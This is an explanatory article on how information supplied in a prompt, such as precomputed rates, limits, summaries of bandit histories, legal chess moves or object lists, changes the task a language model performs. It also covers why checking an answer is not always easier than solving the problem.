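# Hints and Calculation in Language Models: How Supplied Information Changes the Task a Model Performs

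## What a prompt can supply and what is left for the model to do

In research on language models, a *hint* is information in a prompt that is relevant to the answer but not essential to the task. It may be a number worked out in advance, a limit, a list of steps, a piece of advice or the answer itself. Each leaves the model with less work to do, so a higher score with a hint may only mean that the task got easier.

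A language model is a program that takes in text, called the *prompt*, and produces text in reply. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists the usual parts of a prompt: a directive (the instruction or question), sometimes a few worked examples, and often "additional information", such as the sender's name when the task is to write an email. This last category is broad enough to include a bank's list of transactions, an average of that list, and a note with the correct answer.

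Many models also write out intermediate steps, usually called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) elicited these steps by including worked examples of them in the prompt. Developers train reasoning models to write the steps without such examples. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answered at once with a reasoning model, using a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. The first model answered "sugar cube". The reasoning model went through pencils, coffee beans and candles before settling on the coffee bean.

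A *code tool* lets a model write a short program, have a computer run it, and read the result. Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool* describes a sealed-off environment with no internet access where its Claude models can do this. By default, Claude runs code for calculations with many steps or large numbers and does simple arithmetic directly, but a user can ask it to use code.

### One decision, five prompts

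Suppose a bank must flag an account if more than 3% of its payments came back unpaid. One account has 200 payments, and 7 of them came back. The correct decision is to flag it, but only just, since 6 returned payments would be exactly 3% and would not meet the threshold.

Similar rules exist. Nacha, which sets the rules for the American ACH network for bank-to-bank payments, has a 3% level for debits returned for administrative reasons. Nacha (2025) calculates the rate by dividing the debits returned by the debits originated over the preceding 60 days or two calendar months, and a company above the level faces an inquiry. The example treats 3% as a hard limit, whereas Nacha's *ACH Return Rates and the Case for Transparency* (2019) describes the administrative figure as a level "rather than a hard-and-fast threshold", because such returns have several causes.

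Now suppose that every prompt opens with the rule and ends with the question whether to flag the account. Only the middle differs.

| Level | What the prompt shows about the account | What is left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 200 payment records, each marked "paid" or "returned" | Count, then divide and compare |
| Count | "7 returned of 200" | Divide, then compare |
| Rate | "Return rate 3.5%, limit 3%" | Compare two numbers |
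| Comparison | "Above the limit" | Read a word and apply the rule to it |
| Answer | "Flag" | Copy |

LearnLab's *Hint sequence* describes a similar progression in tutoring software for students, which gives a more specific hint each time a student asks for more help, ending with the "bottom out hint". A teacher wouldn't treat a correct answer after the last hint as equal to one the student found unaided, and the same caution applies to a model's score.

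When a prompt supplies only the records, someone has to decide which payments belong in the calculation as well as count them. For a different limit, 0.5% for unauthorised debits, Nacha accepts as the denominator either the debits originated in the period or the debits in the files that carried the original entries. A model that receives the finished rate, "3.5%", doesn't have to decide which payments to include, and can't tell how someone else decided.

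Chain of thought and code tools make the table's distinctions slightly less clear, because a model can produce for itself the information that prompts lower in the table supply. Given the records, it may write "7 returned", then "3.5%", then "above the limit", and then "flag". With a code tool, the model has to write a program that adds up the right column and read the output correctly. The supplied information may also change the method. Under Anthropic's description, two hundred records seem to call for code, while 7 divided by 200 is simple enough to answer directly.

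### The task as a function

Write *x* for the *raw data*, meaning the unprocessed facts of the case. Here *x* is a list of 200 entries, r₁ to r₂₀₀, each of them 1 if the payment came back and 0 if it didn't. The task is then a function f:

f(x) = "flag" if (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀₀) / 200 > 0.03, and "do not flag" otherwise.

Suppose someone computes a value φ(x) from the records and puts that in the prompt instead. If φ(x) is the count k, the model only has to compute g(k) = "flag" if k / 200 > 0.03. If φ(x) is the rate p, it only has to compute g(p) = "flag" if p > 0.03. If φ(x) is already the word "flag", g returns its input unchanged. In every case g(φ(x)) = f(x), so the right answer stays the same but the model has less to compute. The function g is the *remaining task*, the work the model must still do given the supplied information. The value φ(x) is a *derived feature*. It is a *sufficient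 feature* if it keeps everything in the raw data that the best decision needs, as the count and the rate do here.

Psychologists had a version of this distinction well before language models. Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, called two representations *informationally equivalent* if each can be constructed from the other, and *computationally equivalent* if the same inferences can also be drawn from each with about the same amount of computation. His example is a rectangle, twice as long as it is high, with one line cutting it into two squares and another running from corner to corner. To determine whether the lines cross inside the rectangle, someone with a verbal description and the axioms of geometry has to prove a theorem, someone with coordinates has to solve a pair of equations, and someone with a drawing can just look, although all three have the same facts. The five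 payment prompts are not even informationally equivalent, since nobody can reconstruct 200 records from "3.5%", but they all support the same decision.

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, stress that the efficiency of a representation depends on the operations its user can perform on it. Physics students who don't know how to draw inferences from a diagram will find even a good diagram largely useless. For a program with a counting loop, working from the records is hardly more difficult than working from the rate.

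Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into mathematics. In classical information theory, processing data can never add information about an answer: if Y is the answer and t any function, then I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I stands for the information that one variable carries about another. Xu and colleagues replace the all-powerful reader in that theory with a limited family of predictors, V. They define H_V(Y|X) as the lowest average surprise, −log of the probability placed on the right answer, that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X. The *usable information* is the reduction in surprise that X makes possible:

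I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ means seeing nothing. Decryption is their illustration. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same classical information for anyone who could in principle break the code, but for an ordinary reader the usable information in the encrypted version is close to zero.

The payment example works the same way. Say that half the accounts in a test deserve a flag, and let V contain only predictors that can compare one number with a cut-off and cannot add. Without any data, the best such predictor gives each answer a probability of one half, and its surprise is 1 bit. Given the rate, its surprise falls to 0, so the rate holds 1 bit of usable information. Given the records instead, it can use only one payment, which barely helps because most payments go through even on bad accounts. By the classical measure, both inputs hold the full bit. If V also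 contains predictors that can count and divide, the difference in usable information disappears. A gain from supplying the correct rate is therefore a sign that the model was making mistakes in the counting or the division, not that it now reasons better.

### Why equal accuracy is not equal ability

A model's score with the records and its score with the rate measure success at two different functions, and how far each score reflects the ability behind it depends on the accounts in the test. Scores of 95% on both therefore don't show that the model calculates as well as it compares.

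If a few accounts in a test have 30 or more returned payments out of 200 and the rest have at most 2, a model could get every account right from the records without counting, using only a rough impression of how often the word "returned" appears. It would also get every account right from the rate. If the accounts have 6 or 7 returned payments instead, the rough impression is nearly useless because a miscount by one can reverse the decision, while comparing 3.5% with 3% is no harder than before. The balance of the test also matters. If 95 of 100 accounts are fine, a model that always answers "do not flag" scores 95% at every level of the table, including the one where the prompt contains the answer.

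Two models with the same score can also fail for unrelated reasons. One may miscount long lists, while another may count perfectly but treat "more than 3%" as "3% or more", which gives wrong answers only for accounts with exactly 6 returned payments. On some mixtures of accounts they will score the same, and only their individual errors will show which one miscounts.

### The kinds of supplied information

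A *derived feature* is a value that someone computed from the raw data before the model saw it, such as the count or the return rate. It describes a particular case, so it varies from account to account.

A *limit*, or *threshold*, is the value at which the decision changes. In the payment example, the rule sets it at 3% for everybody. Some limits have to be computed. If the rule were "flag an account whose return rate is more than double its own rate last year", the limit would depend on the account's history, and a prompt that supplied the limit would also supply a derived feature. Once the model has a limit, its task is *verification*, which means comparing a value with a limit or checking a proposed answer, rather than finding the limit or the answer.

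A *procedure* is a series of steps, unlike a limit, which is a value. "Count the returned payments, divide by the total, and flag the account if the result is above 0.03" is a procedure. The model doesn't have to find the method, but it still has to do all the counting and dividing. *Explicit computation* means working out an answer by steps that are correct for every valid input, whether the model does it in text or in code.

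A *rule of thumb*, or heuristic, also tells the model what to do and can look very much like a procedure, but it usually gives a good answer without guaranteeing one. One such rule is "Flag the account if two of its last 20 payments came back." It takes seconds to apply, but it misses the account in the example if all 7 returns happened early on. It also flags an account with only 2 returned payments out of 200 if both are recent. That second mistake is a *false alarm*, a valid case that the model rejects or flags.

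*Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient processes that "ignore part of the information", and how well they perform has to be tested. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) discuss a decision tree that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. One question uses an age cut-off of 62.5 years, and how far a patient is from the cut-off makes no difference. So a sharp numerical limit doesn't by itself turn a rule of thumb into a full procedure.

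An *answer hint* states or encodes a proposed final answer, right or wrong, for example "A colleague thinks this account should be flagged." Unlike a rule of thumb, it doesn't have to be applied to the data to give an answer. Some derived features are close to answer hints. "Above the limit" is a value computed from the records, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the answer from it.

### Three questions about a hint

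The easiest way to test a hint is to run the same accounts with and without it and compare the model's accuracy. Higher accuracy shows that the hint was useful, but that alone doesn't show how the model used it, because copying "flag" from the prompt raises the score just as careful division does.

The gain may not survive when the supplied information is wrong. Suppose the prompt contains the 200 records and also states a return rate of 2.5%, when the true rate is 3.5%. A model that counts the returns can catch the error, but one that relies on the stated rate will clear an account that it should flag. If the false rate *replaces* the records, however, no model could do better, and the wrong decision is the fault of whoever wrote the prompt. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, extra information never reduces what the best predictor can achieve on average, because the theory requires that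 a predictor always have the option of ignoring its input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the measure for a single case can still be negative, which means that the model would have done better without the input. Only a test can show whether a real model ignores a bad hint.

One way to find out which rule the model is applying is to vary the number of returned payments and see where its answers change. A switch between 6 and 7 returned payments out of 200 fits the 3% rule. A switch between 10 and 11 would point to a cut-off of 5%, whatever the prompt said. A cut-off inferred from a model's decisions is an *implicit threshold*. If the cut-off moves with something that should be irrelevant, such as the account holder's name, that is *threshold drift*. Accuracy alone may not reveal a wrong cut-off or a drifting one. For example, a model that uses 5% instead of 3% gets a perfect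 score on a test without any accounts between the two.

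## Derived features: giving the model values already worked out

In the payment example, the records exist before the model sees them, and a single division gives the value that determines the decision. Some of the most detailed experiments on derived features use a harder kind of decision, where the data depend on the model's own earlier choices. Researchers call it the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who picks one of several slot machines in each round and sees only what that machine pays. To earn as much as possible over many rounds, the gambler has to return to the machine that has paid best so far (*exploiting*) but also try machines with few plays so far (*exploring*). A website that chooses which video to recommend has the same problem, with clicks in place of money.

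The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the difference between the expected total from always choosing the best option and the expected total from the player's choices. If the best option pays 0.6 per round and the others pay 0.4, each wrong choice adds 0.2 to the regret, so a player who chooses wrongly in all 100 rounds has a regret of 20. A good player makes wrong choices less often over time, so their regret per round falls towards zero.

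### When a summary of the history is sufficient

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, use regret to define a sufficient feature. Let H be the full list of past choices and rewards, φ(H) a text that someone makes from it, and REG the regret after T rounds. Then φ is sufficient if

lim (T → ∞) [ lowest REG/T with φ(H) − lowest REG/T with H ] = 0.

In the long run, the best player who sees only the summary does as well per round as the best player who sees everything.

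The definition is permissive. A summary that led to 500 bad choices at the start and none afterwards would be sufficient, because the average loss per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The feature can also leave the model almost nothing to work out. A prompt that contains only the name of the option a good algorithm would pick is sufficient, like the word "flag" in the payment example. And because the definition concerns the best possible player, a sufficient feature can still be of no use to a particular model. But if the feature is sufficient and the model keeps choosing badly in the long run, the fault is in how the model used the feature.

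### Three ways to write out the same history

Take three options after 100 rounds. The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB, gives every option a value and picks the option with the highest one:

value = average reward so far + α√(ln t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the player has tried this option, and α is a weight, here set to 1. Nie and colleagues call the average the *exploitation value* and the second term the *exploration bonus*. The bonus shrinks as N grows. It also rises very slowly with t, so that the algorithm returns now and then to an option it has neglected.

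| Option | Tries (N) | Average reward | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Second | 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| Third | 30 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

UCB picks the second option, although the first has the better average, because ten tries are not much evidence. If each reward is either 0 or 1, an option with a true average of 0.70 still has about a 15% chance of giving five or fewer 1s in ten tries. If the second option's average stayed at exactly 0.50, UCB would choose it 23 more times before going back to the first.

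A prompt can present this history as a *raw list* of 100 lines, each with an option and its reward. It can give *summary statistics*, which are the average reward and number of tries for each option, plus the number of rounds. Or it can add the exploitation value and the exploration bonus, which Nie and colleagues call *algorithm-guided support*. All three are sufficient, since anyone can compute the summary from the raw list and the bonus from the summary.

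The remaining tasks are very different, though. With the raw list, a model that wants to follow UCB has to count, average, take logarithms and square roots, add, and pick the largest result. The summary removes the counting and averaging. Nie and colleagues point out that, in theory, a model given the bonus only has to add and pick the largest sum, which here means comparing 0.60 + 0.28, 0.50 + 0.68 and 0.45 + 0.39.

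### GPT-4 with a summary

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, compared the first two formats on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. In their main task, one of five buttons paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. They also varied whether the prompt suggested balancing exploration and exploitation, whether the model wrote a chain of thought, and a few other settings. Total reward over 100 rounds is noisy, so they counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the model never pressed the best button in the second half.

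The only setup that worked combined GPT-4, the suggestion to explore, the summary, and a reminder at the end of the prompt to reason step by step. None of its ten runs had a suffix failure, compared with five of ten with the most basic prompt.

The summary did not help when Krishnamurthy and colleagues made it the only change to the basic prompt. Six of ten runs failed. GPT-4 pressed the button with the highest average in 99% of rounds, up from 52% with the raw list. The summary removed the arithmetic, but the model then seems to have chosen by the averages and paid little attention to the number of tries. This is the *greedy* strategy, which would pick the first option in the table above. A program that followed it had suffix failures in about half its runs.

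Krishnamurthy and colleagues reran the successful prompt with the raw list instead of the summary to isolate the summary's effect. Each version had 40 runs of 200 rounds. Suffix failures occurred in 12% of runs with the raw list (about five runs) and 3% with the summary (about one). The difference is in the expected direction, but with such small numbers some of it could be luck.

### Computed values in EVOLVE

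Nie and colleagues tested all three formats on two small open models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B, and two larger models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used 16 versions of the plain bandit problem, with 5 or 20 options. They also built two *contextual* bandits, in which the best choice depends on the user. In these, the model recommended one of 10 or 30 films to a stream of users. Each user had a short description and five numbers representing their taste.

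Their score is a *win rate*, the share of pairwise comparisons that a setup won. They ran every setup 30 times on each task, and a setup won a comparison only if its total reward was higher by a statistically significant margin. The percentages therefore depend on which other setups were included, and they don't measure how often a setup chose correctly.

| Format | Gemma-2B | Gemma-9B | Flash | Pro | Flash, contextual | Pro, contextual |
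|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Summary | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| Computed values | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |

UCB itself won 90.6% of its comparisons on the plain bandits, and its contextual version won 96.4%.

The contextual tasks had by far the largest gains. The percentages fit 28 comparisons per setup, so Pro went from 2 wins to 18. This makes sense given the calculation that the computed values replaced. For each film, the contextual algorithm fits a regression of past ratings on the five taste numbers and inverts a matrix to measure the uncertainty of its estimate. The sample prompts ask for only a film title, and it is hard to see how a model could do all that without writing anything down.

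On the plain bandits, Pro also gained about 14 points over the raw list, but it gained just as much from the summary. The bonus, the one part of UCB that involves a square root, added nothing. For Flash, the effect depended on the number of options. With 20 options, the computed values raised its win rate from 21.9% to 37.9%, but with 5 options they lowered it from 33.6% to 26.6%. Perhaps Flash could keep rough track of five options from the raw list, and the extra figures made the task harder.

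Both Gemma models did worse with the computed values than with the raw list, although all their scores are near the bottom. Gemma-9B also spread its choices more evenly as the rounds went by, as if the growing evidence had no effect, whereas UCB spreads its choices early on and then concentrates them.

Win rates can understate how far a model is from the algorithm. Nie and colleagues also measured how often each player chose the best option, averaged over the tasks in which every reward was 0 or 1. After 1,000 rounds, UCB had chosen it 65.0% of the time, while Flash had chosen it 10.7% of the time with the summary and 16.8% with the computed values. If the tasks with 5 and 20 options count equally, picking at random would give 12.5%. Even Pro reached only 23.9% with the computed values, about the same as with the summary.

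A program that added the two supplied numbers and picked the largest total would match UCB, apart from rounding. So the gap between 16.8% and 65.0% must come from the remaining work of adding and comparing.

### Why models fall short when so little is left to do

One reason is that the sample prompts Nie and colleagues print list an "exploration bonus" and an "exploitation value" for each option and tell the model to balance exploration with exploitation, but never mention adding the two numbers. Someone who knows UCB will recognise them. In the plain bandits, a model that doesn't make the connection has four figures per option (the number of tries, the bonus, and the average under two names) and no rule for combining them. The model therefore still had to recall the rule and apply it. A prompt that also stated the rule would supply a procedure, which is a different kind of help.

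The numbers themselves weren't always usable. In a sample contextual prompt from early in a run, all ten films have an exploration value of 0.010. Nine have an exploitation value of 0.000 and the tenth has −0.001, so adding the two values produces a nine-way tie. The algorithm uses unrounded values and may well rank one film highest, but three decimal places are too few to show which. Formatting a value for the prompt can therefore remove information the model needs.

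Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Flash on choices made by the algorithm, with the computed values included in the training examples. On the contextual tasks, this raised its win rate with those values from 46.4% to 89.3%, close to the algorithm's own 96.4%. The values were evidently good enough, and the untrained model hadn't been making full use of them. The results on the plain bandits fit this explanation less well. The same kind of training left Flash at 28.3%, slightly below the untrained model, while training on raw lists raised it to 65.6%. Nie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning benefits from the richer detail in complete sequences, but they don't test that explanation separately.

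There is also evidence that models fail to act on what they have worked out. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied three sizes of Gemma 2 on the bandits from EVOLVE. The models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, yet 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy. Schmied and colleagues call this a *knowing-doing gap*. With ten options and 50 rounds, even the largest model tried only about 65% of the options, and it had mostly stopped trying new ones after ten rounds. Without a chain of thought, all three sizes tried about a quarter of the options.

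The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, used a cruder strategy of copying the most frequent option in its prompt. When Schmied and colleagues filled its history with repetitions of one option, it chose that option 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The largest model did so 14% of the time. A model that copies the most frequent option will benefit little from an exploration bonus, which is highest for the options that appear least.

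### Newer models

The EVOLVE results are for models from 2024. Later studies find that many models still settle on an option too early, but they don't repeat the comparison of the three formats. It is therefore unclear how a current model would handle the two computed numbers, though some of the newer work is relevant.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separately measured how well a player gathers evidence and how well it uses the evidence it has, two abilities that bandit tasks mix together. In their task, a player presses any of four buttons between 2 and 15 times. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player must then name the one that differs. The two abilities could be measured separately because the presses earn nothing. Longer reasoning reduced losses from poor use of evidence by an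 average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choice of presses by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning used evidence at least as well as the human participants, but every model was worse than the humans at choosing which buttons to press.

A summary of the history, such as an average, helps a model use the evidence. If current models can increasingly use evidence by reasoning, a supplied average replaces a step they already do well. They are weaker at choosing what to try next, and an average doesn't help with that.

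In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) report the experiment closest to the earlier ones. They adapted the best prompt from Krishnamurthy and colleagues and supplied the average reward of each option. In the simplest version, three options always paid exactly 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once would have been enough to identify the best. They scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 always choosing the worst.

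When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", the lightweight model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15, the same as UCB. The open model Qwen3-32B did almost as well, but OLMo-3.1 32B, also open, did clearly worse. So at least some recent models can handle a small bandit problem when given a summary, whereas in 2024 this took GPT-4 and a carefully built prompt.

Then Austin and colleagues named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 for Qwen3-32B, depending on the scenario, and to between 0.17 and 0.27 for Gemini. In one scenario OLMo reached 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option in every round. The averages in its prompt were correct throughout, but an average exists only for an option the model has tried. Since OLMo only ever chose "Highest", its prompt never included an average for a better option.

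Studies in other settings find the same early commitment. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had to delegate 50 tasks to one of two partner models. In most runs they picked one within a few rounds and stayed with it, and sometimes it was the worse one. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often commit early to an inferior option when not explicitly prompted to explore. Training on bandit problems doesn't necessarily fix this. The models in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) had lower regret after training, but they also permanently abandoned the best option more often than the untrained model did.

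Model size is a poor guide too. In *TextBandit* (2025), which suppressed written reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-8B chose it 37.5% of the time.

### Legal moves in chess

In chess, the list of legal moves is a derived feature, since anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the position. The list doesn't show which move is good, but choosing from it removes the risk of an illegal one. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play against an opponent that moves at random. In the standard setting, a model can call one tool to see the board and another to get the list of legal moves. It forfeits the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action or move, so illegal moves can lose it the game even against such a weak opponent.

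They then changed what two models could see, with 30 games per setting. Counting a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point, their percentages correspond to these totals out of 30:

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model can call a tool for legal moves | 18.5 | 22 |
| List always in the prompt, no tool | 20.5 | 28 |
| No list and no tool | 11 | 26 |

Without access to legal moves, Grok 3 Mini got much worse and o4-mini got better. Kolasani and colleagues take this to mean that some models need the help, while others may be better off relying on their own reasoning. But between the first row and the third, the model loses both the information and a tool it had to manage. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, since neither has the tool. There, the list of legal moves adds 9.5 points for Grok 3 Mini and 2 for o4-mini, and 2 points in 30 games could easily be chance.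 On this reading, o4-mini did better because it had one tool fewer to manage, rather than because it lacked information, and it could already work out most legal moves without help.

### Objects in visual puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 fifty of the easier puzzles with every grid typed out cell by cell, and it solved 13. When a separate program first listed the objects in each grid with their properties, GPT-4 solved 23. GPT-4 is an old model, so these counts are useful only for comparing the two formats.

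In a further experiment, the researchers made simple puzzles in two versions, one with horizontal shapes and one with the same shapes turned upright. In text, a horizontal bar is an unbroken run of characters, while the pieces of a vertical bar are scattered over several lines. On puzzles about filling in shapes, GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 horizontal versions and 1 of 50 vertical ones without the list of objects. With the list, it solved 48 horizontal and 49 vertical. The rule it had to discover was the same in both versions, so the step that the list replaced was finding the objects.

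GPT-4's explanations also improved. With the typed-out grids, only 3 of its 13 correct answers came with correct reasoning, compared with 20 of 23 with the objects.

The result is less impressive because the program that listed the objects is a puzzle solver, and the researchers chose the fifty puzzles because it could already solve them. The program has several ways of dividing a grid into objects, and for each puzzle it supplied the division that best suited its own solution. Knowing how to divide the grid can be a good part of the answer. On all 400 puzzles in the public training set, the gain was much smaller, from 81 to 97.

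When Xu, Li and colleagues added the relations between objects to the most successful prompt, GPT-4 solved 16 puzzles, down from 23. The list was still as accurate and complete as before, but GPT-4 apparently couldn't ignore the relations where they didn't matter, as an ideal reader would have.

### Causal features in hospital data

A derived feature can also fail because it leaves too much out. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues asked models to predict seven outcomes for intensive-care patients, including death in hospital and sepsis. Each patient's full description had more than 250 values, such as diagnoses, drug doses and laboratory results. Many of these were derived features, for example the median of all readings from the first 24 hours.

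The researchers then ran three *causal discovery* algorithms, which try to infer from data how variables influence each other. For each outcome, they kept only the features that an algorithm identified as direct or indirect causes, and gave the models this shorter list instead of the full one.

The shorter lists often lowered performance. One algorithm's selection caused the largest drop, while the other two brought small gains for some models. Wang and colleagues explain that causal discovery relies on strict assumptions that hospital data often violate, so it may find only a few causes. It also discards features that are strongly associated with the outcome but don't cause it. Suppose doctors give a certain drug mainly to patients who are already close to death. The drug doesn't cause the deaths, but including it in the input would help a model predict them. A list of causes is therefore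 not enough for prediction, though it may be what a doctor needs to choose a treatment.

Some models did benefit from having less to read. Wang and colleagues also asked each model to use its own medical knowledge to choose relevant features. With the features it chose, the small model Qwen3-8b improved slightly at ranking patients by risk. Its score on the older of the two datasets rose from 0.637 to 0.652, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its score for yes-or-no predictions fell from 0.521 to 0.470. The larger Gemini-2-Pro gained almost nothing on either measure on that dataset.

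### When a derived feature helps

A derived feature is most likely to help if it keeps what the decision depends on, the model can read and use it, and it replaces a step the model does badly. The causal lists left out information that the decision depended on. The exploration bonus in the plain bandits mostly failed because the model could not read it or did not know how to use it. The legal moves made little difference to o4-mini because it could already find them. The features in the contextual bandits came closest to meeting all three conditions and had the largest gains.

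Which steps are hard for a model depends on its tools and changes over time. A model that can run code could compute √(ln t / N) for every option, or fit the regression for the film recommendations, in a few lines. Supplying the values that took Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2 wins to 18 might help such a model very little, unless it would not compute them unprompted.

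## From solving to checking: when the limit is supplied

A prompt that supplies a limit turns part of the task from solving into checking. Checking is clearly easier than solving for some problems, and many researchers expect it to be easier in general, but it covers several tasks of very different difficulty. A model can also check correctly and then not act on the result.

### Checking, comparing and reading a verdict

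Let R(x, y) = 1 if y is an acceptable answer to problem x, and R(x, y) = 0 if it isn't. *Solving* means producing an acceptable y from x alone. *Checking a proposed solution* means computing R(x, y) from x and y together. *Comparing* means deciding whether a value d exceeds a limit c, given both numbers. Checking and comparing are both forms of verification. A model that finds "above the limit" in its prompt and answers "flag" is only *reading a verdict*, which isn't verification because somebody else has already made the comparison.

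If a colleague looks through the 200 payment records and proposes "flag", a model has to count the returned payments to check the answer, just as it would to solve the problem. The check takes little work only if the colleague also gives the positions of seven returned payments, since the model can then look up those seven records and stop. "Do not flag" has no such short proof, because the colleague would have to point to 194 payments that went through.

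### Why checking should be easier

The usual argument assumes that a proposed solution is quick to test. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in but almost no time to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) adds prime factorisation, where the checker only has to multiply the factors. It also includes the *dual certificate* in optimisation, which is additional evidence that proves a proposed solution is the best possible.

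The next premise is that finding a solution takes a search. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone who can check solutions can also find them, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference between solving and checking is therefore the computation the search requires. Whether a clever method can always avoid that computation is the P versus NP question, which is still open. *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) states it as whether every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently.

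The argument fails when there are few possible answers, because checking a bare answer then can't be much easier than solving the problem. A reliable checker can solve a yes-or-no decision with a single test, since if "flag" is wrong, "do not flag" is right. It can solve a multiple-choice question with four options in at most three tests.

The argument also assumes that a task with fewer steps is easier for a language model. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defends this assumption by arguing that a model writing out a solution has to find a whole consistent chain of deductions, while a checker only examines an existing one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) are sceptical in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, arguing that the number of steps in the ideal procedure should hardly matter if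 a model answers by something like approximate retrieval from its training data.

A last premise usually goes unstated, namely that a model which has done the check will act on the result.

### How well models check

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on problems that a simple program can check. In one, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a small graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. Checking a colouring means going through the connections one by one, yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. Its overall accuracy as a checker was 72.4%, but 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 76.4%.

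When GPT-4 checked and revised its own colourings for up to 15 rounds, its success rate fell from 16% to 2%. With a program as the checker, the rate rose to 38%, even though GPT-4 learned only that its last attempt was wrong. It did just as well (40%) when the researchers repeated the original question up to 15 times and let the program pick out a correct answer. Self-checking helped on one task, a block-stacking puzzle, where success rose from 40% to 55%.

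In another task, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. When it checked expressions that equal 24, it calculated the value as 24 in 81.6% of cases but accepted only 79.1% as correct. So in some cases it calculated the value correctly and still gave the wrong verdict.

A year later, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) got much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem, checked each one many times, and kept the one with the highest average score. It got 8 of 15 problems right on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 1 from a single attempt and 4 from taking its most common answer. On one problem, only one of the 200 solutions was correct and 124 gave the same wrong answer, but the correct solution scored 0.98 on average and the common wrong one 0.36. Ranking tolerates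 more error than a single accept-or-reject decision, since a checker that is too harsh on everything can still put the right answer on top. Zhao and colleagues still describe the models' checking ability without such help as remarkably weak.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice result is less surprising than it sounds, because a solver has only a few options to consider, so being given an answer to check saves little search.

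Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish gaps between solving and checking that come from computation, as in a Sudoku, from gaps in factual memory and in taste. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and they retained recognition better than production when training moved on to other facts. But when the researchers trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer and often still accepted the old one as correct too.

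They also asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score about half the time. When the question proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The average, 84%, isn't directly comparable to the 50%, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a correct final score. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the 50% that a constant answer would achieve, which leaves 34 points. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to either ability, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a score the model doesn't remember.

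Reasoning did make a difference in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each prompt contained 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". A model either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. The score, F1, combines the share of chosen words that were right with the share of right words that were chosen. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 at judging and 0.67 at listing. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.01, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it shrank from 0.08 to 0.035. Even a model with 3 billion parameters could write the rule as a short program almost perfectly, and running that program gave the full list, so the difficulty was in producing the whole list in one go.

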